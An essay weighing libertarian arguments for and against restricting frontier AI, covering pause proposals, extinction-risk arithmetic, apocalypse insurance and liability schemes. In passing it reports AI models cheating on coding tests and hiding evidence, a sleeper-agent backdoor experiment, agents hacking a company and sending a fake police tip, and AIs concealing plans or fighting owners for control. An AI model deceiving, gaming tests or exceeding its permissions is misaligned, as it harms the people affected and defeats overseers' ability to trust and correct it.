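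Yudkowsky and Soares still want an enforced international halt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions that Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon both praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint that month. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions.

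Alexander now supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. It goes far beyond SB 1047. That autumn he fell out with some of his allies over a different strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), under which companies and their staff would stop without waiting for anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people who are building something that might kill everyone should normally stop and tell others to stop too. He thought he and Alexander differed less in practice than it appeared.

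A voluntary pause needs no exception to libertarian principles, because nobody forces the company to stop. Its familiar weakness is that a careful company may lose the lead to a careless one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety and product work, and start again if no one followed. That would limit how far it could fall behind, though a rival could wait for it to give up the pause.

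In 2022 Grace urged her colleagues to think about slowing AI, and by 2026 she had grown impatient with their worries about regulating it too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace 2026), she called the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. She likened people who fear that a halt would never end to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames because they might never get warm again. The comparison works if the main harm of too much regulation is delay, but it works less well against people who fear that the enforcing power itself would become dangerous.

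In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thought superintelligence might arrive by early 2028 and wanted AI development paused or greatly slowed within six to twelve months. He recommended lobbying California and pressing AI companies to act without the government. He would lobby Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as that summer's, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to improve too suddenly for Congress to respond, and Congress would have hardly more time on Jurkovic's timeline.

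## The argument that AI is a real exception

Someone who opposes most regulation but wants governments to restrict AI has to explain how AI is different. Calling it dangerous isn't enough, because supporters of other regulations, such as licensing for hairdressers, also cite danger. People who make this exception mostly argue that the usual reasons for not regulating a product stop applying when one mistake could kill everyone.

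### What the usual case against regulation assumes

A libertarian can give several reasons why the state shouldn't license electric bicycles, even though their batteries occasionally catch fire. People notice fires, so the makers find out what went wrong and change the design. A fire hurts the owner and perhaps the neighbours, while people in other cities can learn from it safely. The victims can sue, and buyers avoid brands with a bad reputation. If an office took three years to approve each new battery, many people would go without a cheap and useful bicycle, and that might well do more harm than the fires.

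If a company builds an AI that could wipe out humanity, it may not notice a mistake in time to fix it. Yudkowsky warns in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a superhuman AI might hide what it is thinking until it is ready to act. He points out that current models sometimes cheat on a coding test and then clean up the evidence. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Mowshowitz describes how researchers trained a model to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training barely weakened the hidden behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was safe. The experiment is good evidence that testing can miss a serious fault, though not that models develop such triggers by themselves, since the researchers put this one there on purpose.

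People notice and correct most of the mistakes that today's AI products make. When a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, the judge complains, newspapers report it, and other lawyers start checking. The assumption fails only for an AI powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it. The argument therefore supports restricting the most capable systems, but not requiring licenses for hiring software. Mowshowitz draws a similar line. He told Wiblin that policy should focus on monitoring, and eventually regulating, the training of very large frontier models.

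The harm wouldn't be local either. Nobody could avoid extinction by refusing to use AI, the way a person who distrusts electric bicycles can refuse to buy one. Libertarians also like to let different places try different rules, partly because the rest can learn from a place that chooses badly, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Nor could any victim sue, though compulsory insurance might still deter smaller disasters.

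Customers would provide some protection. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that buyers want AI they can control, so companies will keep getting better at providing it. This is true of faults that buyers can see, since nobody wants an assistant that deletes their files. But a hidden trigger like the one in the experiment wouldn't reduce a company's sales until it went off. Tabarrok also suggests that if nobody will pay for something, it probably isn't very important. Mowshowitz replies that you can conclude little from a missing market until you know why it is missing.

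None of this makes governments better at regulating. Officials would still know less than the companies, and the companies would still lobby them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want rules to prevent extinction hadn't thought much about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He worried that a captured regulator might make extinction more likely. He also distrusts any argument that a terrible policy is worth trying because we are doomed without it. He thinks that if the situation is that bad, people should be especially careful not to ruin whatever chance remains.

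One response to doubts about government competence is to ask for rules that take less skill to run. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, who generally likes Cochrane, a free-market economist, agreed that governments would probably regulate AI badly. The commenter therefore preferred an international pause, which requires less technical competence. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that governments could suddenly set up a Manhattan Project for AI safety in a crisis. He expects them to use blunt measures that someone has already prepared, so he wants a "pause button" ready, even if nobody intends to press it soon.

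Yudkowsky has also become a little less gloomy about politicians. When the people proposing a national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a datacentre abroad. They later added limits on GPU exports. He wrote that politicians are sometimes much more sensible "than angry libertarian literature had led me to believe". This is only one encounter. Even with a simple pause, officials would still have to make hard decisions, such as which models it covers and when to end it.

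### "The Dial of Progress"

In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), Mowshowitz tries to explain why some people he admired rejected the case for an exception. Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had both written dismissively about the dangers of AI, and he found their arguments "bizarrely poor". He suggests that they see society as having a single dial. On this view, turning it up lets builders, scientists and power companies work without asking permission, while turning it down means every project needs approval from somebody who has a reason to refuse.

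A believer in the dial might agree that the ideal policy is more freedom in most areas and a "careful narrow exception" for the risk of extinction, but think that public debate is too crude to produce it. On this view, voters and officials who hear a warning about AI will conclude that technology is bad and turn the dial down everywhere. The resulting AI rules will protect established companies and restrict harmless uses, but do little to prevent extinction. The believer concludes that anyone who cares about progress should support all of it in public and raise worries about AI quietly, with people who can act on them.

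Mowshowitz found an earlier example from March 2020. Hanson wanted to let small groups deliberately infect themselves with Covid and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would mean letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Mowshowitz grants that the Covid debate mostly became a fight between doing more and returning to normal. But people gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings, and he credits those who kept arguing for the sensible version of each measure.

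A simpler objection to the single dial came from one of Zvi Mowshowitz's readers, who pointed out that most people already want governments to regulate superweapons and don't think of such weapons as "progress" at all. The public can therefore favour new medicines while opposing new nerve gases. AI is a harder case, though, because the same system might design both.

Mowshowitz accepts that the dial is partly real. He writes that if he controlled it, he would turn it up as high as it was likely to go, even though this would also speed up AI, because he thinks people in a prosperous society, with room to think and a future worth protecting, would make better decisions about AI. He admits that this might get everyone killed sooner but says he would take the gamble. So his support for the exception depends on being able to restrict AI separately. If he could only choose between more or less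 of everything, he would side with Cowen.

He proposes a trade. People who fear extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration, healthcare and science, and for everyday uses of AI. In return, believers in progress would put more of their effort into those areas. If the subject of extinction bored them, they would decline to discuss it in public rather than make arguments they know are bad.

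Mowshowitz still argues for less regulation outside AI. He told Wiblin that the Jones Act of 1920 is the "platonic ideal" of a terrible law. It allows only ships that are American-built, American-owned, American-crewed and American-flagged to carry goods between US ports, so, he says, almost no ocean cargo moves between them. In *The Week in AI Governance* he writes that he favours far less regulation than most people do. But he criticised a 2025 plan to have an AI tool sort through about 200,000 federal regulations and mark half of them for removal, with officials spending only a few hours cancelling each one. He liked the tool but objected to cutting every rule that the law didn't strictly require. *Ninety-five theses on AI* takes a similar position to Mowshowitz, recommending targeted rules for AI and "comprehensive deregulation across most sectors".

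One weakness of the trade is that progress outside AI may not be achievable. Another reader argued that the fight for it is largely lost because it requires so many people to cooperate, and that ageing societies need AI to make up for their shortage of young workers. Mowshowitz himself suspects that Cowen and Andreessen defend AI so fiercely because they are losing everywhere else. If they are, restricting AI does more harm than it would in a country that also built plenty of houses and power stations.

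### When a year's delay is worth its cost

Whether lost innovation is the larger cost depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year costs 10 million lives, because it would have cured diseases that people die of in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, so this assumes that it would save one in six of them. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. On average, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

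10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00125

or 0.125 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9.8% would be enough. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death on Earth that year, the break-even point would be only 0.75 points.

A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be justified. If each year of delay loses 10 million lives, a 20-year halt has to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and if each year loses 60 million, it has to lower it by 15. So someone could reasonably support a short pause and reject the very long halt that MIRI wants.

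Alexander thinks critics overestimate the harm a slowdown would do. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he defends a joint American and Chinese slowdown under which AI would still reach the level of the best human experts in the 2030s. Even with this slowdown, he expects a cure for cancer by 2035. If he is right, a year's delay might lead to far fewer than 10 million deaths, but his argument relies on forecasts of very rapid progress that his critics reject.

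The 8 billion figure is also debatable. Anyone who counts future generations will put the loss from extinction much higher, which brings the break-even point close to zero. Hanson would put the loss lower. When Mowshowitz wrote that Hanson expected human extinction, Hanson objected to the word and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are so different from them. If machines are our descendants, then a future that belongs to them isn't a total loss, and preventing it is worth less.

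The answer reverses if the rule makes extinction more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which a hit film about an AI catastrophe frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies, while India, China and a few other countries carry on. The United States would lose its influence over the technology. If that raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the year's delay would cause 10 million deaths through lost benefits and another 8 million, on average, through the added risk.

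In practice nobody will be sure which way a rule works. Say that it will either lower the risk by half a point or raise it by half a point, and that you are 60% confident it will lower it. The expected reduction is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

points, which falls short of 0.125. You would have to be more than 62.5% confident. If the rule could move the risk by five points in either direction, a little over 51% would do. The higher the stakes, the less the lost benefits matter and the more everything depends on whether the rule helps or hurts. This is why Ngo's complaint about regulatory capture is so important. A person who thinks most regulations achieve the opposite of their purpose can't simply assume 51% for this one.

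Alexander adds that other dangers grow while people wait, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). If a year without superintelligence added 0.1 points of extinction risk from these dangers, the break-even point would rise from 0.125 to 0.225. He concludes that a delay could sensibly last decades but not centuries.

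A delay also has to accomplish something. Tabarrok asked what anybody could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if AI companies had paused in 2023. Mythos is an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company has kept it from the public. Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind Plan A, replied that their plan would pause only after AI reached the level of top human experts, when researchers could study those systems and use them to work on safety. This answers Tabarrok's objection for Plan A, but not for proposals to pause now.

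The largest difficulty is that nobody can check the estimate. Testing whether a policy lowered the risk from 10% to 9.875% would take roughly 900,000 Earths with the policy and as many without it. People have to rely on arguments about how AI will develop, and well-informed people who weigh those arguments disagree about the risk by far more than an eighth of a percentage point.

Mowshowitz writes that Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence were not going to arrive before 2050. He has considered the argument that the plan's benefits are so great that even a modest chance of superintelligence would justify it. He doesn't think it's obviously right, because the plan has real drawbacks, and a count of lives would leave out some of them, such as the power governments would gain.

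Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says he has no idea whether superintelligence is close or AI is an ordinary technology. He suggests that both camps agree now on a list of warning signs, perhaps a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a pause if enough of them appear. Each side could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz would love such a deal but wonders who would sign it and who would keep to it, since people have crossed earlier red lines with hardly a thought.

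Alexander relies on waiting too. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he replies to people who think it is too early for strong restrictions that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A yet. In Plan A's scenario, they do so in 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become hard to miss. Until then he would spread the idea and take cheap steps that governments can reverse. That is sensible if weaker AIs give a clear warning first, though Mowshowitz told Wiblin of a saying that any response to an exponential comes either too early or too late. The argument for an exception began with the fear that there might be no warning, and waiting looks riskier the more one fears this.

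### Whether the exception is special pleading

Alexander acknowledges a problem with his own position. He calls blocking technology "historically one of the worst possible bets" and says that even a little of it leads to poverty and early deaths. He doesn't think this can be turned into a rule never to worry about any technology. But he thinks a rule against blocking technology "unless it's justified" is useless, because everyone who tries to block one believes their own case is justified.

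A useful principle must specify in advance which technologies it covers. For example, the principle could be that a government may restrict a technology before it fails if a single failure could kill a large share of humanity, including people who never chose to use it, and nobody could repair the damage. People who make an exception for AI are engaged in special pleading if they apply this principle to AI but not to other technologies that meet the same conditions.

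Yudkowsky's main precedent for treating AI as an exception is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still cooperated to slow its spread, and ordinary people didn't have to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear power is different, because even a terrible reactor accident affects only one region. Mowshowitz lists energy among the areas where he wants fewer obstacles.

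Research that makes viruses more dangerous also falls under the principle, since a leak could start a pandemic among people who had never heard of the laboratory. Mowshowitz lists it in *The Dial of Progress* among the things that deserve restraint, and Yudkowsky wanted effective altruists to try banning it before they tried to stop AI. Mowshowitz's list also includes chemical weapons. These kill horribly but are very unlikely to kill a large share of humanity, so he must have another reason for restricting them.

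Ordinary drugs don't meet the test, and they shouldn't if the exception is to stay narrow. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, and the survivors can sue. Yudkowsky would leave such products to willing, informed customers, and Mowshowitz wants more freedom in healthcare. A vaccine that spreads by itself could meet the test, however. Some scientists have worked on vaccines that pass from one animal to another. A human version would reach people who hadn't agreed to it, and if it mutated into something deadly, nobody could recall it. A libertarian who applied the principle consistently would want strict control of that vaccine but very little control of a new heart pill.

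So the exception isn't special pleading in the usual sense, but a critic can accept the principle and still deny that AI belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the danger "a made up threat", and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could suddenly improve very fast, escape control and act against people. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam, and says that people who make such requests tend to change their standard once it has been met.

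Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear weapons partly answers Naam. In 1945 people feared a war among many countries with nuclear weapons, which had never happened. They acted on a forecast, as Yudkowsky wants governments to do with AI, but they had also seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima.

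## The argument that libertarian principles already allow it

Soares (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, argues that a libertarian can want to stop AI companies without making an exception for AI. A strict libertarian would say that any business that puts your life at risk should pay you for the risk or stop.

He starts from the saying that your right to swing your fist ends where my nose begins. A libertarian can want protection from assault without wanting a large state, since he could hire a security firm and take disputes to a private arbitrator.

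His next case is a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust that threatens your child's health. You could hire mercenaries to shut the factory, but the neighbour could hire some too. Soares would rather charge the neighbour for the damage. If the bill is high enough, the neighbour will switch to another metal or contain the dust without being ordered to.

Billing people for the damage they cause only works if they can pay, so Soares brings in liability insurance. He imagines a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they can pay. If each of them has $100,000, an accident costs $1 million, and on average the group will have one accident. They can cover it by putting in $10,000 each. Soares calls going without insurance "theft with extra steps", because they would keep the profits when things went well and leave their victims with most of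 the loss when things went badly.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction. An insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants the company to pay everyone it endangers in advance. This is closer to buying each person's permission and, as one commenter pointed out, isn't really insurance. Soares compares it to air travel. Planes occasionally crash into houses, and a strict libertarian might charge for that risk, though the charge would be tiny. If you would rather have the money than be free of the risk, both sides gain from the trade.

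### Why Soares still asks for a shutdown

Soares doesn't expect anyone to set up this system. He would like civilised people to refuse to trade with a company that hadn't paid, so that nobody had to use violence, but he doubts that the world can organise this. States have cooperated before to limit nuclear weapons, so he asks them to enforce a worldwide shutdown until people know what they are doing or have made themselves intelligent enough to do the job properly. He had gone into technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to succeed. When the research failed, he turned to them as a last resort, "because governments are the tools we have".

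A boycott might work better against AI companies than against most businesses, because AI companies depend on other firms for chips, electricity and buildings. But any supplier could make a fortune by breaking the boycott. It would hold only if nearly everyone believed the danger was real, and in that case a treaty would also be fairly easy to get.

### What the premium might be

Soares gives no prices, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that building a superintelligence carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and that the average person would accept $10,000 to run that risk. For 8.2 billion people the company would owe

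$10,000 × 8,200,000,000 = $82 trillion

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The premium is about 47 times that amount.

The $10,000 figure is low. It values a life at $1 million, whereas American regulators use about $10 million, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). The regulators' value would raise the bill to $820 trillion. Even at $1 million per life, a company that paid its entire $1.75 trillion could buy permission for a risk of only about 1 in 4,700.

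A commenter on Soares's essay calculated that the AI companies would together owe about $100 billion a year even if the risk were much lower. The commenter used expert forecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and spread the payments over 77 years.

All of these calculations assume that a risk ten times as large costs ten times as much, which is doubtful for large risks. Regulators base their figures on small risks, for example on the extra pay that people want for a slightly more dangerous job. Someone who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death won't necessarily accept $5 million for a 50% chance.

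Another commenter would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but with $50 million already in the bank would refuse at any price. A little algebra shows why this is reasonable. Let *p* be the chance of death, and suppose the payment would make your life *k* times as good as it is now. If being dead counts as zero, the deal is worth taking only when

(1 − *p*) × *k* ≥ 1

For a 16% risk, the money has to make life at least 19% better. That is easy to imagine for someone with little money and hard to imagine for someone with $50 million. For a 50% risk, it has to make life twice as good. For our 1% risk, it only has to make life about 1% better. A payment of $10,000 would do far more than that for a poor family, but possibly no sum would be enough for some billionaires.

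Compensation for a risk of extinction should also be higher than for an ordinary risk of death, because extinction would leave no heirs to inherit the money. A miner who takes a dangerous job for the pay can at least leave it to his children if he dies.

### Whether a risk violates anyone's rights

Soares's argument is easiest to accept for people who already think that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them, which some strict libertarians deny. One commenter quoted Murray Rothbard, the best-known theorist of anarcho-capitalism, who wrote that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it. Rothbard feared that rulers could justify any tyranny by pointing to vague future dangers. The commenter added that Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, sees no violation of rights in flying planes over houses or running nuclear power stations. On this view,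 people may have no claim against an AI company until its AI attacks them, when it may be too late for the claim to help them.

Another commenter argued from self-defence. Suppose your neighbour Bob stacks dynamite against your house and lays a fuse, all on his own land, because he thinks it looks cool. You surely don't have to wait until he lights it. Suppose instead that he is building a nuclear reactor at home for scientific research and is much more confident in his skill than you are. He means no harm, but you may stop him if a reasonable person would be confident that he was likely to do serious harm. Before stopping him, the commenter would take the evidence to third parties.

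I don't see an easy way for Rothbard's followers to answer the dynamite case without allowing restrictions on at least some risks. But as the commenter admitted, people don't agree about AI the way they broadly agree about dynamite and reactors. A libertarian could accept the whole principle and still think the evidence against AI companies doesn't meet its standard.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

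In *Foom Liability*, Hanson had already proposed a policy that a legislature could enact. He says he worries less than some people about AI doom in the near future. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was large and impose little burden if it was small.

He reasoned that many particular things have to go wrong before an AI leaps ahead of everyone and kills them. For every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which, for example, an AI tries to hide its plans and fails. If near misses cost companies enough, they will work hard to prevent them, and this should also help to prevent the worst case. He would make companies strictly liable, which means that they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way. Companies would also have to carry insurance, and would owe damages of

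D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, a fixed amount added even when the harm is small, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent owners, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

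*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Suppose the harm was close to nothing, M is $10 million and F is 3. If a court found that the AI was an agent and could handle a wide range of tasks, the company would owe $10 million × 3², or $90 million. If the court also found that the AI meant to deceive, the damages would rise to $270 million. Lawmakers could pick smaller numbers, but any scheme that charges for near misses has to charge a good deal for incidents that did little harm.

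Yudkowsky said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, has worked out the most detailed legal version. He told Filan that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that it would limit their discretion much, because several of the conditions aren't simply true or false, and he sees no good reason to weight them equally.

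Under current American law, a victim usually has to prove negligence by pointing to a reasonable precaution the company failed to take. This is very hard when nobody knows how to make an AI safe. Courts also interpret precautions narrowly. If a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he should have taken a smaller car or stayed at home. Likewise, they wouldn't normally ask whether a company should have built the AI at all. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* recommends strict liability to get around this problem.

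He would use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough honest volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. They sue, and the court asks how much worse things could have gone, given what the company should have known when it released the AI.

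Suppose the court finds that releasing the AI carried a 0.01% risk of a disaster with a million deaths, and one chance in a million that everyone would die. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 / 10,000 + 8,200,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 + 8,200 = 8,300

At $10 million a life, that comes to $83 billion. The court would divide this amount among the lawsuits expected from such an AI, and assign more of it to harms that a company could prevent only in ways that also make the catastrophe less likely.

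A giant company might survive an $83 billion judgment. But if the chance of extinction was one in a thousand, the damages would be about $82 trillion, which the court couldn't collect. The scheme therefore makes the most sense to people who think each AI carries a small risk of catastrophe. On Yudkowsky's estimates, almost any serious near miss would bankrupt the company, and raising the penalty beyond that point would add no deterrence.

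Weil also concedes that his plan does little if the worst disasters come without near misses, which is what people who make an exception for AI fear most. Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making large ones less likely.

### What courts, insurers and legislatures would have to do

Courts could adopt strict liability on their own by classifying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil considers this a fairly modest step, though he doesn't expect it by default. The punitive damages he proposes would need a much larger change. Judges now require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed compensation, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Juries would have to choose between rival experts' estimates. Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, as long as the mistakes aren't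 consistently in one direction.

Weil thinks legislatures are a better option than courts, because a statute can give companies notice before anyone gets hurt, while a court can only rule on the cases that reach it. Hanson's version depends on legislators even more, since they would have to choose the values of M and F, and Weil doubts that judges would make juries use a formula that no statute requires.

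Both men want compulsory insurance. Weil wants it because the head of an AI company may not believe in the danger, but would still have to convince an insurer, whose business is being cautious. As far as he knows, no policy covers more than about $10 billion, enough for roughly a thousand deaths. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds to cover larger losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

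Insurance requirements can be powerful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their insurance and could no longer unload at most large ports, after which Iran's exports fell sharply.

Soares's scheme would need all this, and somebody would also have to price the risk to all of humanity and pay 8.2 billion people.

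### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

No law passed in these two years appears to have adopted Hanson's scheme or Weil's. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to the subject. According to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, it stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously but doesn't create strict liability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

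Several bills went further. One in New York would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the models. It was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). In 2025, Weil endorsed two milder Rhode Island bills. As the Rhode Island General Assembly describes them, a developer could avoid liability by showing that its AI had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. A committee recommended holding a similar 2026 bill for further study.

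The idea has supporters in both parties in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, prefer liability to new rules, though they think existing law is enough. Weil warned in a Bloomberg interview that if an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for, current law might hold nobody responsible. As Stanciuc reports, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to pay if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and are preparing liability bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

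The most ambitious text is a model state bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as a hundred deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. But it doesn't provide punitive damages for near misses or require insurance, so by Weil's reasoning it would do little about the disasters that matter most, which no company could pay for.

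### Objections and replies

Many critics of Soares's essay complained that nobody can set the premium. Insurers price car accidents using data on millions of past accidents, but there are no past extinctions to count. If each life is valued at $1 million and the price rises in proportion to the risk, the forecasters' 0.38% gives a bill of about $31 trillion, and a 50% risk gives one of $4,100 trillion. Whoever chose between these estimates would have enormous power over the industry. One commenter thought this would give lawmakers the kind of discretion that libertarians most want to take away from them. Soares replied that he wasn't proposing a policy, only showing that even a strict believer in free markets should object to what AI companies are doing. Weil has a better answer for his own scheme, which is that a court awarding damages only needs to know how large the risk is, while a regulator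 writing safety rules also needs to know what to do about it.

AI would also benefit people who never paid for it. If an AI cured cancer, its maker would collect only part of what the cure was worth. A company that pays for all the harm it risks but earns only part of the value it creates will build too little, so a consequentialist might subtract the benefits from the premium. Someone who reasons from rights would probably reject this, since a surgeon can't operate on you without your consent just because the operation is likely to help. Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of what their AI later earns. A commenter objected that OpenAI could then promise humanity 91% of the universe instead of 90%, call the difference its premium, and carry on as before.

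If everyone has to consent, one rich person who won't accept any price can stop the project, and the same rule would ground every airline. A court could set an average price and make people accept it, but some of them would then bear a risk they had refused, which is what Soares objected to. The demand that people pay for externalities can also extend to harms that others don't believe in. One commenter imagined a believer who bills his neighbours for sins that might lead God to send a hurricane. Another replied that courts can settle which harms are real, but only if people share some view of cause and effect. Someone who thinks AI doom is a fantasy would see the apocalypse premium as similarly unfounded.

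An $82 trillion bill would also amount to a ban. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, shows why the amount of insurance matters. Its author first thought Hanson's plan would be a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely pause if it required insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Soares would accept his premium stopping the industry, just as he would accept a lead factory closing because it couldn't pay for the harm to the children it poisoned.

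Under a price, unlike a ban, a company that cut the risk enough could go ahead without waiting for a government to lift the ban, which should matter to libertarians. If it cut the risk from 1% to one in a million, it would owe $8.2 billion instead of $82 trillion. It would still have to convince somebody that the risk had fallen, but under Weil's insurance requirement, it could try another insurer if one turned it down.

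## The free-market objection that governments will fail here too

A government has to write and enforce any AI law, whether the law makes companies buy insurance or shuts them down. People who make an exception for AI usually blame incentives when other regulation fails, as with the Jones Act or slow drug approvals. Yet they want the same kind of officials to understand a danger that experts disagree about, restrain some of the richest companies in the world, and keep their own militaries from building what may be the most powerful weapon in history. Officials might not even get much credit for succeeding, because the public wouldn't see anything unusual if they kept AI from killing everyone.

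A bigger danger gives the public a better reason to want good regulation without necessarily giving officials a better reason to provide it, so a critic can make this objection without thinking that officials are stupid or that AI is safe.

### Short horizons, organised interests and armies

Maxwell Tabarrok, the blogger who asked what a pause in 2023 would have achieved, made this objection in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* in April 2024. He accepts that AI companies may put the world at risk. But he thinks supporters of regulation also have to show that governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives, which he doubts.

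He expects politicians to neglect the risk of extinction because nearly all the harm would fall outside their own country or after their time in office. Governments already leave debts for future generations to pay, and subsidise fossil fuels while ignoring a carbon tax. This argument is more convincing for a danger fifty years away than for one that might arrive within two elections. As one commenter pointed out, at least some officials care about themselves, their children and their grandchildren.

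According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But public choice theory predicts that organised lobbies will often defeat a majority like this one. As of July 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

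Tabarrok also expects well-organised groups to shape any rules that pass. At a congressional hearing on AI in May 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

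Finally, governments want AI for their own armies and police. Tabarrok points to nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian power while racing each other to build bombs. As a result, the world got nuclear weapons but little nuclear electricity. He expects AI regulation to slow the technology overall but favour its most dangerous uses.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, makes much the same prediction. He thinks that if activists convince the US government that AI is supremely powerful, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. In his view, activists have already made this mistake once, by inspiring the founders of the AI companies. In 2013 he asked a couple of leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, why their publicity wouldn't speed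 up AI. Both already knew the argument and agreed that it might.

David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, objected that government involvement can't be measured on a single scale, since a state can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI. And if companies do the basic research, slowing them down also slows the militaries that rely on it, whatever the government intended. This is a good answer as long as the research stays in the companies, but Landau-Taylor expects the government to hire the same researchers and continue their work.

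Someone can also want more regulation because governments have bad incentives. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes policymakers who dismantle safety rules in the hope of winning an AI race, and concludes that countries need stronger rules. Governments in a race have more to gain from a treaty, but they may also find it harder to trust one another enough to sign it.

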